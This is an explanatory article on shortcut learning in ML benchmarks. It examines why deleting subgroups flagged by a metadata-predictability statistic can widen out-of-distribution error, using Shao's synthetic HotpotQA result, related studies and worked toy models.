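# Deleting High-Risk Subgroups to Fix Benchmark Shortcuts, and Why It Can Worsen Out-of-Distribution Error

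## Shortcuts, subgroups and the two ways a gap can widen

A benchmark is a collection of items with known answers, or labels, that researchers use to train or score machine-learning models. It has a shortcut when a model can predict the labels from something other than the material the benchmark should test. A common remedy is to identify the groups of items most exposed to the shortcut and delete them. In *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, Shao (2026) did this to a synthetic version of HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, and the deletion widened the gap between error on familiar data and error on unfamiliar data. Shao had built that synthetic benchmark to expose the weakness of a screening statistic, so it is unclear how far the result generalizes.

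### A benchmark with a shortcut

A hypothetical dataset has 1,000 questions, each with a short passage that determines the answer. Of these questions, 600 ask for a name or a date. The other 400 are yes/no questions, and 380 of them are labeled "yes".

The passage is the *evidence*, the part of the input that should determine the answer. Question type is *metadata*, meaning any attribute of the item other than its evidence, such as answer type, source or date. It is also a *shortcut* here, because it predicts the label but isn't what the task should test. A model that answers "yes" to every yes/no question gets 95% of them right without using the passage. The *protocol* is the set of rules by which the benchmark's makers collected, labelled, split and scored the items, and something in those rules presumably caused the 380 to 20 imbalance.

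The best-known real benchmark that looked much like this is VQA, a large set of questions about photographs. *Yin and Yang* (2015) reports that answering "yes" to all of VQA's yes/no questions was right 68% of the time, and that a neural network given only the question was right more than 78% of the time. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) reported that always answering "yes" to questions beginning "Do you see a" was 87% accurate. They traced the pattern to the fact that the people writing the questions could see the image, since people rarely ask whether a picture contains a clock tower unless it does.

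Researchers have no single formal definition of a shortcut, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) divides the input into a core part and a spurious part, and defines a shortcut as a case where the target *y* still depends on the spurious part in training once the core part is known, but no longer does in deployment. This definition is a little too strict for the invented benchmark, where the question and passage together fix every answer. Question type therefore adds nothing for a perfect reader, but a model may well learn the "yes" rule because it is easier. Ease of learning matters at least as much as extra information, and it is the basis of the account in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Two rules can fit the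 training data equally well but disagree elsewhere, and a learner that prefers simple rules will take the shorter one whether or not it is the intended one.

### Subgroups and the statistics that flag them

A *subgroup* is a set of items that share an attribute. The attribute may be metadata, as with "all yes/no questions", or a combination of shortcut and label, as with "yes/no questions whose answer is no". Those 20 "no" questions are *counterexamples*, items on which the shortcut points to the wrong label. The standard example in image classification is Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. Its counterexamples are the minority groups, which *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) describes as landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

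A *shortcut statistic* is any number, such as the 95% above, that measures how well the shortcut predicts the label for an item or a group. Shao uses MPDS, a group-level ratio that compares a metadata-only predictor with the full system, and a separate measure, ΔEvi, for how much accuracy depends on the evidence. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) score individual questions. They train a text-only model on part of a visual benchmark and record how well it does on each remaining question. A model that receives only part of the input is called a *partial-input baseline*.

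A *high-risk subgroup* is a group that the statistic flags as most exposed, and *post-hoc deletion* means removing flagged items or groups from an existing dataset and leaving the rest unchanged. What gets removed depends heavily on whether the statistic is applied to groups or to single items. Flagging by question type removes all 400 yes/no questions, including the 20 counterexamples. Flagging item by item would mostly remove the other 380 and keep the counterexamples. Both methods count as deleting the high-risk items, but there is no reason to expect them to have the same effect.

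A coarse statistic can also miss the shortcut. Goyal and colleagues warn that balancing the answers across the whole VQA dataset would not have been enough, because questions starting "Is there a clock" had the answer "yes" 98% of the time, while those starting "Is the man standing" had the answer "no" 69% of the time. Across many such questions, the totals can look balanced even though the wording still gives away most answers.

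### In-distribution error, OOD error and the worst group

*In-distribution error* is a model's error rate on data drawn the same way as its training data. *Out-of-distribution (OOD) error* is its error rate on data drawn differently. The *OOD gap* is OOD error minus in-distribution error.

Suppose a model reads the passages to answer questions about names and dates, with 10% error, and answers "yes" to every yes/no question. On 1,000 questions like the training set, it gets 60 of the 600 name-and-date questions and 20 of the 400 yes/no questions wrong, an in-distribution error of 8%. On an OOD test with the same mix of question types but yes/no answers split 200 to 200, it gets 60 and 200 wrong, an error of 26%. The OOD gap is therefore 18 percentage points.

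An average hides how uneven this is. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) computes *worst-group accuracy* by measuring accuracy on each subgroup separately and taking the minimum. The model above has an average in-distribution accuracy of 92% but a worst-group accuracy of zero, because it fails every question whose answer is "no". Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that validation and test splits often contain the same spurious correlation as the training data, so a model like this can score well throughout development.

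The OOD test therefore has to deliberately break the link between shortcut and label. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) does this for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. In training, task A always comes with visual cue A and task B with cue B; the OOD test swaps the cues. The experiment also records how often the robot attempts the task that matches the cue instead of the one in the instruction. This count is useful because the OOD error rate alone doesn't distinguish failures caused by the shortcut from other failures.

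### Three operations that all pass as filtering

Deleting the high-risk group from the *training data* changes the model but not the test, so any change in the scores reflects what the model learned or failed to learn. In the example, the new model would have been trained on no yes/no questions, so it could not have learned the "yes" rule or practised answering such questions from a passage.

Deleting the group from the *test data* changes the measurement but leaves the model unchanged. In the example, removing the yes/no questions from both tests leaves 600 items and 60 errors in each. In-distribution error rises from 8% to 10%, OOD error falls from 26% to 10%, and the gap disappears, but the model still answers "yes" to every yes/no question. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) notes a similar effect in its analysis of 2,561 questions that no model had answered correctly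 without the image, where accuracy without the image is zero by construction. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) cautions that filtered test sets may also differ from the originals in content and difficulty, so a change in score may be unrelated to the shortcut.

Deleting from both the training and test sets changes the model and the measurement at once, and a simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate the two effects. Scoring the old model on the new test can. Goyal and colleagues report such a score, although they repaired VQA by adding images rather than deleting questions. The winning system of the 2016 VQA challenge scored 60.4% when trained and tested on the original data. The same trained system scored 54.2% on the balanced test, and 56.1% after retraining on a balanced training set of about the original size. Changing the test thus lowered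 the score by about six points, and changing the training data raised it by about two. Comparing only the first and last scores would have shown a drop of about four points and no sign that retraining had helped.

Brown and colleagues make a matching distinction between *training failures*, where biased training data stops a model from generalising, and *evaluation failures*, where the test set contains patterns a model can exploit. Deletion might fix either kind of failure, but its effect on each has to be tested separately.

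### Two ways a gap can widen

A finding that the OOD gap widened is ambiguous even when the test is held fixed. Suppose a model starts with 10% in-distribution error and 30% OOD error.

| | In-distribution error | OOD error | OOD gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| After, if OOD error rises | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| After, if in-distribution error falls | 5% | 30% | 25 points |

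The gap can widen because OOD error rises, which means the model does worse on unfamiliar questions. It can also widen because in-distribution error falls, in which case the model does better on familiar questions and the same on unfamiliar ones.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) give a clearer example in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. One model has 80% accuracy on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while another has 90% and 76%. The second model has the larger gap, 14 points compared with 5, but is slightly more accurate on the shifted data. To address this, they propose two measures. *Relative robustness* is the change in shifted accuracy caused by an intervention. In the table, it is minus 10 points where OOD error rises and zero where only in-distribution error falls. *Effective robustness* is shifted accuracy minus the shifted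 accuracy expected of a standard model with the same in-distribution accuracy.

By that last measure, the fall to 5% and 30% may still count against the model. Among the ImageNet classifiers that Taori and colleagues tested, better standard accuracy almost always came with better accuracy on a re-collected test set, so a model that gained 5 points on the first and nothing on the second would have fallen below the trend. It is unclear how far this applies to text, since *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes much messier relations between the two scores in language tasks, some of them V-shaped.

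A narrower gap can also be misleading. If a deletion raised error from 10% to 25% in distribution and from 30% to 35% out of distribution, the gap would halve even though the model got worse on both. *Leaving Reality to Imagination* (2023) mentions this danger when it defines the measure. Some gaps cannot be fully closed. In an example from *WOODS* (2022), a set of benchmarks for time series, a model has 85% accuracy in distribution and a gap of 75 points, but the best predictor that ignores the shortcut could reach only 75% accuracy, so 10 of those points could not be recovered.

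Deleting questions from the test set can also widen the gap, even if the model stays the same. If an auditor of the invented benchmark mistook the 20 "no" questions for mislabelled ones and removed them from the in-distribution test, the error there would drop from 8% to about 6% and the gap would grow from 18 points to 20. Interpreting a wider gap therefore requires knowing which error changed and whether the test set changed too. Shao reports the wider gap on synthetic HotpotQA but not the two errors used to calculate it.

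### Defects of items and defects of the protocol

Deletion is a reasonable tool for faults in particular benchmark items, such as duplicates, questions that leak their own answers, and wrong labels. *HLE-Verified* (2026) audited Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, and passed only 668 items unchanged, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) deals with leaked answers in employment tribunal cases by having people mark which test cases give away the outcome, then comparing scores on the clean and leaky sets. In both studies, the bad items can be deleted, and the remaining items are sound with respect to that fault.

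Other faults come from how the makers produced all the items. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) gives examples of both kinds from a study of 2,047 tabular datasets. Copies of test rows in the training data inflate scores, and removing them fixes the problem. But when data with a time order are split at random, a model can train on later rows and be tested on earlier ones. No single row is at fault, so there is nothing in particular to delete. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) audited ten benchmarks for AI agents and found a similar divide. Most flaws affected either one task or all of them, and some were design choices rather than bugs.

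Screening tools are much better suited to item-level problems. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) looks for items that don't fit with the rest of the test. This makes sense when most of the test is good, but if every item shares a defect, none stands out.

Deletion can still correct some protocol defects. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, found that the design experts preferred was in slot A in 239 of their 250 pairs, so always answering "A" scored 95.6%. They fixed this by randomising the sides. Deletion could also have balanced the slots, by keeping the 11 pairs with the preferred design in slot B and 11 of the others, but it would have removed 228 pairs.

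The invented benchmark's 380 "yes" labels could have come from either of two sources. The question writers, like VQA's, may have tended to ask about things they could see in the passage. In that case each label is still true of its passage, and deleting 360 of the yes/no questions would leave a balanced subset of 40. Or a script may have assigned the labels from the question's form without consulting the passage. The label counts and the shortcut statistic could be identical in both cases. Tests should establish whether deletion can repair the second kind of benchmark at all, and how often real benchmarks resemble it.

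## The HotpotQA deletion experiment and the statistic behind it

Shao audits weak-label benchmarks, whose labels come from simple rules rather than human annotators. Such a rule might label an item from its question type, the form of its answer or the wording of a claim. The labels can then have little to do with the passages attached to the questions. Shao checks for this with two numbers, the Metadata Prior Dominance Score (MPDS) and ΔEvi. The paper describes the deletion experiment in a single sentence, so judging it mostly means working out what MPDS was flagging.

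### How MPDS and ΔEvi work

The formula for MPDS is:

MPDS = Acc_meta / Acc_full

Acc_meta is the accuracy of a predictor that is given only an item's metadata and outputs the most common label for that metadata. Acc_full is the accuracy of the full system under audit, which is also given the question and the evidence. An MPDS near 1 means the metadata predictor does about as well as the full system.

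ΔEvi is a difference:

ΔEvi = Acc_full − Acc_shuf

To compute Acc_shuf, Shao keeps each question with its label and randomly permutes the evidence between items, so a question about a film might be paired with a passage about a river. Shao scores the system's answers to these mismatched items against the original labels and averages the results over eight independent permutations (K = 8). The null hypothesis is that the system's accuracy doesn't depend on which passage comes with which question, in which case ΔEvi should be about zero.

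In the invented benchmark from the previous section, a metadata predictor gets the 380 "yes" questions right and almost nothing else, so Acc_meta is about 38%. The model from that section, which reads passages only for names and dates, has an Acc_full of 92%, giving an MPDS of about 0.41. Shuffling the passages ruins the name-and-date answers but leaves the "yes" answers unchanged, so accuracy drops to about 38% and ΔEvi is about 0.54. Both numbers look healthy, but within the yes/no group MPDS is 1.0 and ΔEvi is zero. An audit that reports only whole-benchmark figures would miss this problem, which is a good reason to compute both numbers for each group.

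### What the audit found

Shao applied the audit to three synthetic tasks and three datasets built from real benchmarks. The synthetic tasks imitate the question-answering benchmarks HotpotQA, Natural Questions (NQ) and TriviaQA. The first real dataset, SNLI, contains sentence pairs, and the model must decide whether the second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. The second, FEVER, contains factual claims to check against Wikipedia passages and label "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The third is a version of HotpotQA rebuilt from its real questions and retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs.

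| Benchmark | Predictability without the evidence | ΔEvi |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic NQ-style | MPDS 1.0 | 0 |
| Synthetic HotpotQA | MPDS 0.643 | 0 |
| Synthetic TriviaQA-style | – | 0.808 |
| SNLI | Hypothesis-only accuracy 0.598 | −0.010 with a weak reader, 0.26 to 0.37 with transformers |
| FEVER | – | 0.13 with a weak reader, 0.63 to 0.68 with transformers |
| Reconstructed HotpotQA | Question-only accuracy 0.975 | About 0 with both |

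Shao calls the pattern in the synthetic NQ-style task *direct coupling*, meaning that metadata predicts the labels as well as the full system does and the evidence makes no difference. A metadata check alone would catch this. Synthetic HotpotQA is a case of *latent coupling*, where the evidence also makes no difference but MPDS is only moderate, so a metadata check alone might well have missed the problem.

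The reconstructed HotpotQA looks like a real example of the same failure, but it is a weak one. Shao replaced the benchmark's own answers with labels assigned by a heuristic based on question type, answer type and the number of supporting facts. Of the 600 evaluation items, 578 were labelled FULL and 22 CONFLICT. Always guessing FULL is therefore right 96.3% of the time, and the question-only baseline's 97.5% amounts to seven more items. The evidence can hardly affect accuracy on this set. Even a perfect reader that guessed FULL whenever the passage made no sense would lose only the 22 CONFLICT items after shuffling, so its ΔEvi would be below 0.04. Shao accordingly treats this set as a warning case, not clean proof that the evidence is irrelevant.

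### The result depends on the reader

A *reader* here is the model that answers from the question and the evidence together. Shao began with a simple one, a logistic regression on weighted word counts, which gave a ΔEvi of −0.010 on SNLI. Four transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, gave clearly positive values: 0.367 for BERT, 0.295 for DistilBERT, 0.264 for SciBERT and 0.256 for ELECTRA-small. The premise did matter, but the logistic regression couldn't use it, probably because adding up the weights of single words is a poor way to compare two sentences.

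Shao's procedure therefore reruns the test with stronger readers when a low-compute reader gives a near-zero ΔEvi. Only a value that stays near zero counts as a warning. This is sensible, but it means that ΔEvi depends on the reader as well as the dataset. On the same SNLI data, BERT's value is more than 40% higher than ELECTRA-small's.

Shao's error bars are standard deviations across permutations, mostly between 0.002 and 0.006, so they don't include variation between training runs. When Shao trained SciBERT on FEVER with a second random seed, ΔEvi fell from 0.658 to 0.634, a change about ten times the first run's standard deviation across permutations. This doesn't affect whether FEVER passes, but a change that size would matter for a benchmark near the borderline. Shao recommends at least 20 permutations for serious audits, but more training seeds would probably help more.

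Very strong readers pose a different problem because they may have already learned the answers. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 real-world claims from the fact-checking benchmark AVeriTeC. The model got 81.0% right from the claim alone and 87.3% with the correct evidence, a difference of four claims. An auditor who saw only those two scores might conclude that the labels barely depend on the evidence, when the model may have already learned most of the facts. But with passages from a simple keyword search, accuracy fell to 38.1%, far below its score with no evidence. Shuffling also supplies poor evidence, so a strong reader could show a large ΔEvi on a benchmark it can mostly answer without a passage.

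### A large ΔEvi does not rule out a shortcut

FEVER is Shao's positive control. The audit should find that evidence matters here, and it does, but the scoring complicates this result. With shuffled passages, the FEVER model abstained on 1,980 to 1,994 of the 2,000 items in every permutation. Abstaining is the right response to an unrelated passage, but Shao keeps the original labels, so each abstention on a "supported" or "refuted" claim counts as a mistake and raises ΔEvi.

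A model could get the same result by checking only whether the passage is on topic. It would abstain when the topics differ and otherwise guess "supported" or "refuted" from the wording of the claim, without checking any facts against the passage. If the wording reveals the label for 80% of such claims, the model scores 80% on them with the right passages and zero with the shuffled ones, so its ΔEvi on those claims is 0.80.

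There is some evidence that models learn this sort of rule. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) trained fact-checking models on SciFact, a benchmark of scientific claims, using different kinds of "not enough information" examples. These examples contained unrelated passages for some models and, for others, passages that were on topic but didn't settle the claim. The researchers then tested the models on 54 on-topic cases that human annotators had confirmed as insufficient. Models trained on unrelated passages labelled only 21.6% of these correctly and 57.4% as supported, while models trained on closely related passages labelled 69.1% correctly. A shuffled passage is nearly always unrelated, so ΔEvi can't distinguish a model that evaluates the evidence from one that detects a change of subject.

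A model can also be sensitive to evidence and still rely on a shortcut. On SNLI, SciBERT had a ΔEvi of 0.264 but reached 59.8% accuracy from the hypothesis alone, compared with about 33% for guessing among three labels. On FEVER, *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) kept each claim fixed and swapped its evidence. Classifiers that could see the claim reached about 84% accuracy but tended to stay with the original claim's answer when the evidence changed. Shao describes SNLI as evidence-sensitive with some signal left in the hypothesis, and says that ΔEvi tests whether the identity of the evidence matters, not the quality of the reasoning.

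### What MPDS leaves out

MPDS, the statistic behind the deletion, has more serious weaknesses than ΔEvi. Because it is a ratio, it doesn't show how high either accuracy is. MPDS is 1.0 whether the metadata predictor and the full system are both right 50% of the time or both right 80% of the time. In the first case the task may be too hard for the system, and in the second the metadata may reveal most of the answers. Shao acknowledges that the ratio mixes up metadata strength with task difficulty.

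Using a better model also lowers MPDS, even if the data don't change. If metadata alone gets 50%, replacing a model that scores 50% with one that scores 80% lowers MPDS from 1.0 to about 0.63. Whether a group counts as high-risk can therefore depend on which model the auditor used.

The ratio also gives credit for guessing the most common label, which requires no metadata. Shao computes a corrected form:

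MPDS₊ = (Acc_meta − c) / (Acc_full − c)

Here *c* is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label in the dataset. The synthetic NQ-style task scores 1.0 on both versions, while synthetic HotpotQA drops from 0.643 to 0.03.

These two figures imply that *c* is about 0.632 times Acc_full. If the full system were perfect, always guessing the most common label would score about 63.2% and the metadata predictor would score 64.3%, so metadata adds at most about one percentage point. Nearly all of the apparently moderate MPDS comes from the skew in the labels.

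Metadata leaves more than a third of the full system's accuracy unexplained, and the evidence doesn't explain it either, since ΔEvi is zero. The remainder must come from the parts of the input that Shao left in place, presumably something in the question that the metadata predictor doesn't use. Shao lists as a limitation that the metadata features are hand-designed and may miss more complex combinations. If so, MPDS doesn't measure most of the main shortcut in synthetic HotpotQA.

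Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) had already described a version of this problem in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. They argued that high accuracy from a partial-input baseline shows that a dataset is cheatable, but low accuracy doesn't show that it is clean. They built artificial datasets with trivial patterns that appear only when a model sees the whole input. They then found such patterns in SNLI, where a hypothesis-only model given a few trivial cues from the premise solved 15% of the examples that earlier work had classed as hard. ΔEvi wouldn't expose these patterns either, because shuffling the premises breaks trivial matches between premise and hypothesis as thoroughly as meaningful ones, so accuracy falls in both cases.

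For deletion, the more worrying error is a false alarm. Suppose 95% of the answers in a group of yes/no questions are "yes", every answer is true of its passage, and the system reads each passage correctly. The metadata predictor scores 95%, the system scores 100%, and MPDS is 0.95. In a second group, a script assigned "yes" labels at random in the same proportion, and the system always answers "yes". MPDS for this group is 1.0. A filter with a cutoff of 0.9, for example, would delete both groups because it detects only that both are skewed, even though the items in the first group are good.

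### The deletion result

Shao used MPDS to filter synthetic HotpotQA, removing what the paper calls the dominant high-risk group, and the OOD gap got worse. Shao concludes that MPDS-based filtering is "not a reliable fix" and, more broadly, that post-hoc deletion is not enough once the shortcut is part of the protocol.

The paper has no appendix and doesn't report the size of the change, which group Shao removed, how many items it held, or whether they came from the training data, the test data or both. It also doesn't report whether the gap widened because OOD error rose or because in-distribution error fell.

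The experiment also lacks a *random-removal control*, in which the experimenter deletes the same number of items at random and retrains. This omission matters because the dominant group was presumably large, and a model with much less training data will often do worse. If deleting the flagged group widened a gap from 18 points to 24, and deleting as many random items widened it to 23, then five of the six added points would not depend on which items were deleted. If random deletion left the gap at 18, the choice of group would account for all six. Shao's result is compatible with either outcome of the random deletion.

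The paper's other tests suggest one way the choice of group could have mattered. Its OOD analysis shifts the mix of answer types, and under that shift performance collapses completely on the synthetic NQ-style task and worsens on SNLI and both versions of HotpotQA. If the deleted group consisted mostly of one answer type and the OOD test contained many items of that type, deletion would have removed the training examples most relevant to the test. Shao doesn't test this explanation.

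The corrected score suggests another explanation. A metadata predictor beats the overall most common label only in groups where some other label is more common. On synthetic HotpotQA it beat that baseline by about a point at most, so it must have guessed the same label for nearly every item. The groups may then have differed mainly in how skewed their labels were and how well the full system did on them. In such a dataset, a filter that picks the group with the highest MPDS is selecting for skew or difficulty, which gives little information about the shortcut the system was using. It would not be very surprising if removing that group failed to help.

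The result is therefore stronger evidence against MPDS as a filter than against deletion in general. A filter built on a statistic that detected the real shortcut might have done better. But if no label in the dataset depends on its passage, every subset has the same defect, and a better filter might not have helped. Shao's broader conclusion depends more on this argument about protocols than on the experiment. A later section discusses the argument.

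Shao constructed a dataset in which removing the highest-risk group reportedly did not narrow the OOD gap. A constructed example is a legitimate way to show that this can happen, but it doesn't show how often it happens in practice, and Shao found no natural benchmark with latent coupling. The closest candidate was the reconstructed HotpotQA, which had 578 identical labels. Deleting one group from one dataset designed to defeat the screening statistic is not enough to establish a general rule about deletion.

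### Risk scores for inspection

Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, use a risk score to choose which images a person should look at, rather than which to delete. They trained image classifiers on five datasets with deliberate shortcuts. In their version of CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to tell blond hair from non-blond hair. The training set had 4,500 blond women and 500 blond men, and the proportions were reversed for people without blond hair. A model could get 90% of the training images right by using gender alone.

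For each test image, the researchers mapped which regions had influenced the classifier. They compared this map with maps from two other models, one that predicted the shortcut attribute (gender, in CelebA) and one that did the intended task after training on balanced data. They then put images with similar patterns together, forming eight overlapping groups. On one half of the test set, they measured the classifier's error rate in each group. They used those rates to rank the images in the other half, and checked how many of the classifier's errors on that half fell in the top 20%.

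Random selection would have found 20% of the errors. Selecting by risk score found between 31.5% and 73.8%, depending on the dataset and the model. For the CelebA transformer, which was about 87% accurate, the 100 highest-ranked images out of 500 contained roughly 41 of its 64 errors. A reviewer who checked those 100 images would find most of the errors, but would also look at about 59 images the model had classified correctly. A deletion rule would discard those 59 images along with the errors.

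The two kinds of score can also flag opposite items. MPDS is high where the shortcut works, because the metadata predictor is usually right there, while the score used by Achara and colleagues is high where the classifier fails, often on counterexamples to the shortcut. In one CelebA group, the model was wrong on nine of the ten most typical images. Nine of the ten showed men and eight showed blond people, so at least seven showed blond men, a combination that was rare in training. These are the images to examine first, but they would be about the worst ones to delete from a training set, since a model can learn from them that blond hair and gender are separate.

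The researchers also tried ranking images by simpler measures. When they ranked images by how closely the classifier's map matched the shortcut model's map, the top 20% held only 17% to 37% of the errors, and in three of ten cases held fewer than random selection would find. Ranking by how little the classifier's map matched that of the model trained on balanced data worked much better, with the top 20% holding 34.5% to 79.5% of the errors. In these datasets, failure to use the right evidence predicted errors better than apparent use of the shortcut. The setting differs from Shao's, but the result gives some support to Shao's view that a measure of shortcut strength needs to be paired with a measure of evidence use.

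Even the better score was unstable. When Achara and colleagues retrained the models from scratch, any two runs shared only 26% to 53% of their top-ranked images. This is tolerable for inspection, because each list still contains far more errors than a random sample and the reviewer makes the final decision. But a deletion rule based on a single run would remove a substantially different set of images each time someone retrained the model.

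## How deleting a group changes the rule a model learns

Deleting a group from the training data changes how well the shortcut predicts the label, on average, in the remaining items. This can make a model rely more or less on the shortcut, depending on whether the shortcut pointed to the right or wrong label in the deleted group. MPDS doesn't record that direction. A small mathematical model shows how the same procedure can succeed or can backfire, as Shao reports for synthetic HotpotQA.

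### One core signal and one shortcut

Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, studies a classifier with two inputs. The inputs and the label are each +1 or −1. One input, the *core signal*, stands for the evidence and matches the label equally often in every group. The other, the *shortcut*, matches the label more often in some groups than in others.

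Li describes both inputs by their correlation with the label. A core signal with correlation γ matches the label with probability (1 + γ)/2, so γ = 0.4 means that it is right 70% of the time. The shortcut's correlation in group *e* is ρ_e, which can be negative. At ρ_e = −0.8 the shortcut matches the label only 10% of the time, so a model that did the opposite of what the shortcut suggests would be right 90% of the time. If group *e* makes up a share w_e of the training data, the shortcut's average correlation is:

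ρ̄ = Σ w_e ρ_e

Li proves that if ρ̄ is greater than γ, the trained classifier follows the shortcut whenever it disagrees with the core signal. The proof covers logistic regression with unlimited training data and a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. It assumes that the two labels are equally common and that the core signal's errors are independent of the shortcut's. The same derivation shows that the classifier follows the core signal if ρ̄ is between −γ and γ, and predicts the opposite of what the shortcut suggests if ρ̄ is below −γ.

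Whether following the shortcut is harmful depends on the test group. If the shortcut has correlation ρ_test in that group, the shortcut rule has an error of (1 − ρ_test)/2, while the core rule has an error of (1 − γ)/2. The shortcut rule is worse than the core rule only if ρ_test is less than γ, and worse than guessing only if ρ_test is negative. Li's simulations use γ = 0.55 and ρ̄ = 0.80, so the classifier tends to learn the shortcut. With these values, the core rule is wrong 22.5% of the time. The shortcut rule is wrong 65% of the time on a test group with ρ_test = −0.30, but only 15% of the time on one with ρ_test = 0.70.

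If the core signal is always right (γ = 1), the classifier still gives some weight to a shortcut with positive ρ̄. But as long as ρ̄ is below 1, this weight is too small to override the core signal, so the classifier makes no mistakes in any group.

### A deletion that backfires

Li doesn't apply the model to deletion, but it is easy to do so. In an invented example, the core signal has γ = 0.4 and the training data contain two groups:

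| | Share of training data | Shortcut correlation | Accuracy of the best guess from the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.4 | −0.8 | 90% |
| Group B | 0.6 | +0.5 | 75% |

The average is ρ̄ = 0.4 × (−0.8) + 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.02. The two groups almost cancel out, so the classifier follows the core signal.

An auditor who measures how well the shortcut predicts the label within each group will flag group A, where it is right 90% of the time. MPDS divides this figure by the classifier's accuracy, which doesn't change the ranking because the classifier is right 70% of the time in both groups. The ratios are about 1.29 for A and 1.07 for B. But once the auditor deletes group A, ρ̄ rises to 0.5, above γ, and the retrained classifier follows the shortcut.

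| | Rule learned | Error on group B | Error on the original mix | Error on a test group with ρ_test = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | Core signal | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| After deletion | Shortcut | 25% | 51% | 75% |

The OOD gap starts at zero. If the auditor also deletes group A from the in-distribution test, the gap grows to 50 points and in-distribution error falls from 30% to 25%. If that test keeps both groups, the gap grows to 24 points. In both cases, error on the unfamiliar group more than doubles.

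Group A was the reason the classifier didn't learn the shortcut, even though the group looked like the worst part of the dataset. In 90% of its items, the label did not match the shortcut.

After the deletion, ρ̄ is only 0.1 above γ, so the result is less certain with limited data. Li gives a bound for a simpler learner that picks whichever of the two rules makes fewer errors on *n* training items. This learner picks the shortcut with probability at least 1 − exp(−*n*Δ²/8), where Δ is ρ̄ − γ. Here the bound is about 71% with 1,000 items and 99.8% with 5,000.

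The example also assumes that the classifier must use the same shortcut weight in both groups. A more flexible model might tell the groups apart, perhaps from the wording of the question, and learn the reversed shortcut in A and the ordinary one in B, since both are more accurate than the core signal. The opposing shortcuts would no longer cancel out, and deleting A might have little effect on how the model treats B. Large language models can often recognize a question's type, so it's unclear how often cancellation protects them.

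### A deletion that helps

Now suppose γ is still 0.4, but group A has a share of 0.4 and a shortcut correlation of 0.9, while group B has a share of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.2. The average correlation is 0.48, which exceeds γ, so the classifier follows the shortcut. The auditor again flags group A, where the shortcut is right 95% of the time. This time deletion lowers ρ̄ to 0.2, and the classifier switches to the core signal. On the test group with ρ_test = −0.5, error falls from 75% to 30%. Error on the original mix rises from 26% to 30% because the shortcut was more accurate than the core signal there.

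If group B's correlation had been 0.6 instead of 0.2, deletion would have lowered ρ̄ only from 0.72 to 0.6. The classifier would have kept following the shortcut, and its error on the test group would have stayed at 75%.

The direction of the change follows from a short calculation. Deleting a group *g* with share w_g changes the average by:

w_g (ρ̄ − ρ_g) / (1 − w_g)

Deletion therefore lowers ρ̄ if the group's correlation is above average and raises it if below. A group where the shortcut strongly predicts the *wrong* label is well below average, but it ranks near the top on a statistic that ignores the sign. An auditor who knows what the shortcut is can avoid this mistake by computing ρ_g with its sign. It's harder to know whether the deletion will move ρ̄ across the threshold, because this requires estimating γ, the strength of the evidence itself.

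### Losing the counterexamples

Most real datasets have no group that is as large as the first group A and in which the shortcut is usually wrong. Their counterexamples to the shortcut are few and scattered, so a fairly small deletion can remove most of them.

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) tested this on MNLI in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. MNLI is a successor to SNLI that covers more kinds of text and has 393,000 training pairs. In MNLI, a hypothesis that shares most of its words with the premise usually follows from it. Only 727 of the pairs labelled as not following have a hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise. The researchers deleted pairs with this label, starting with those that had the most word overlap, and tested the models on HANS, a set of pairs designed to expose the word-overlap shortcut.

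With the full training data, accuracy on HANS was 62.5% for BERT and 77.1% for the largest model, RoBERTa-large. After the researchers removed 6.4% of the data, most of the pre-trained models did little better than guessing. Deleting the same number of pairs at random barely changed HANS accuracy. This control, which Shao's experiment lacks, shows that accuracy fell because of which pairs the researchers deleted, not because the training set was smaller.

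The number of counterexamples a model needs depends on how hard they are. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on HANS pairs, accuracy quickly reached 100%. On PAWS, where two sentences share the same words but often differ in meaning, accuracy reached only about 90% even with 11,990 training pairs. The few hundred counterexamples left after a deletion might therefore be enough to prevent one shortcut but far too few to prevent another.

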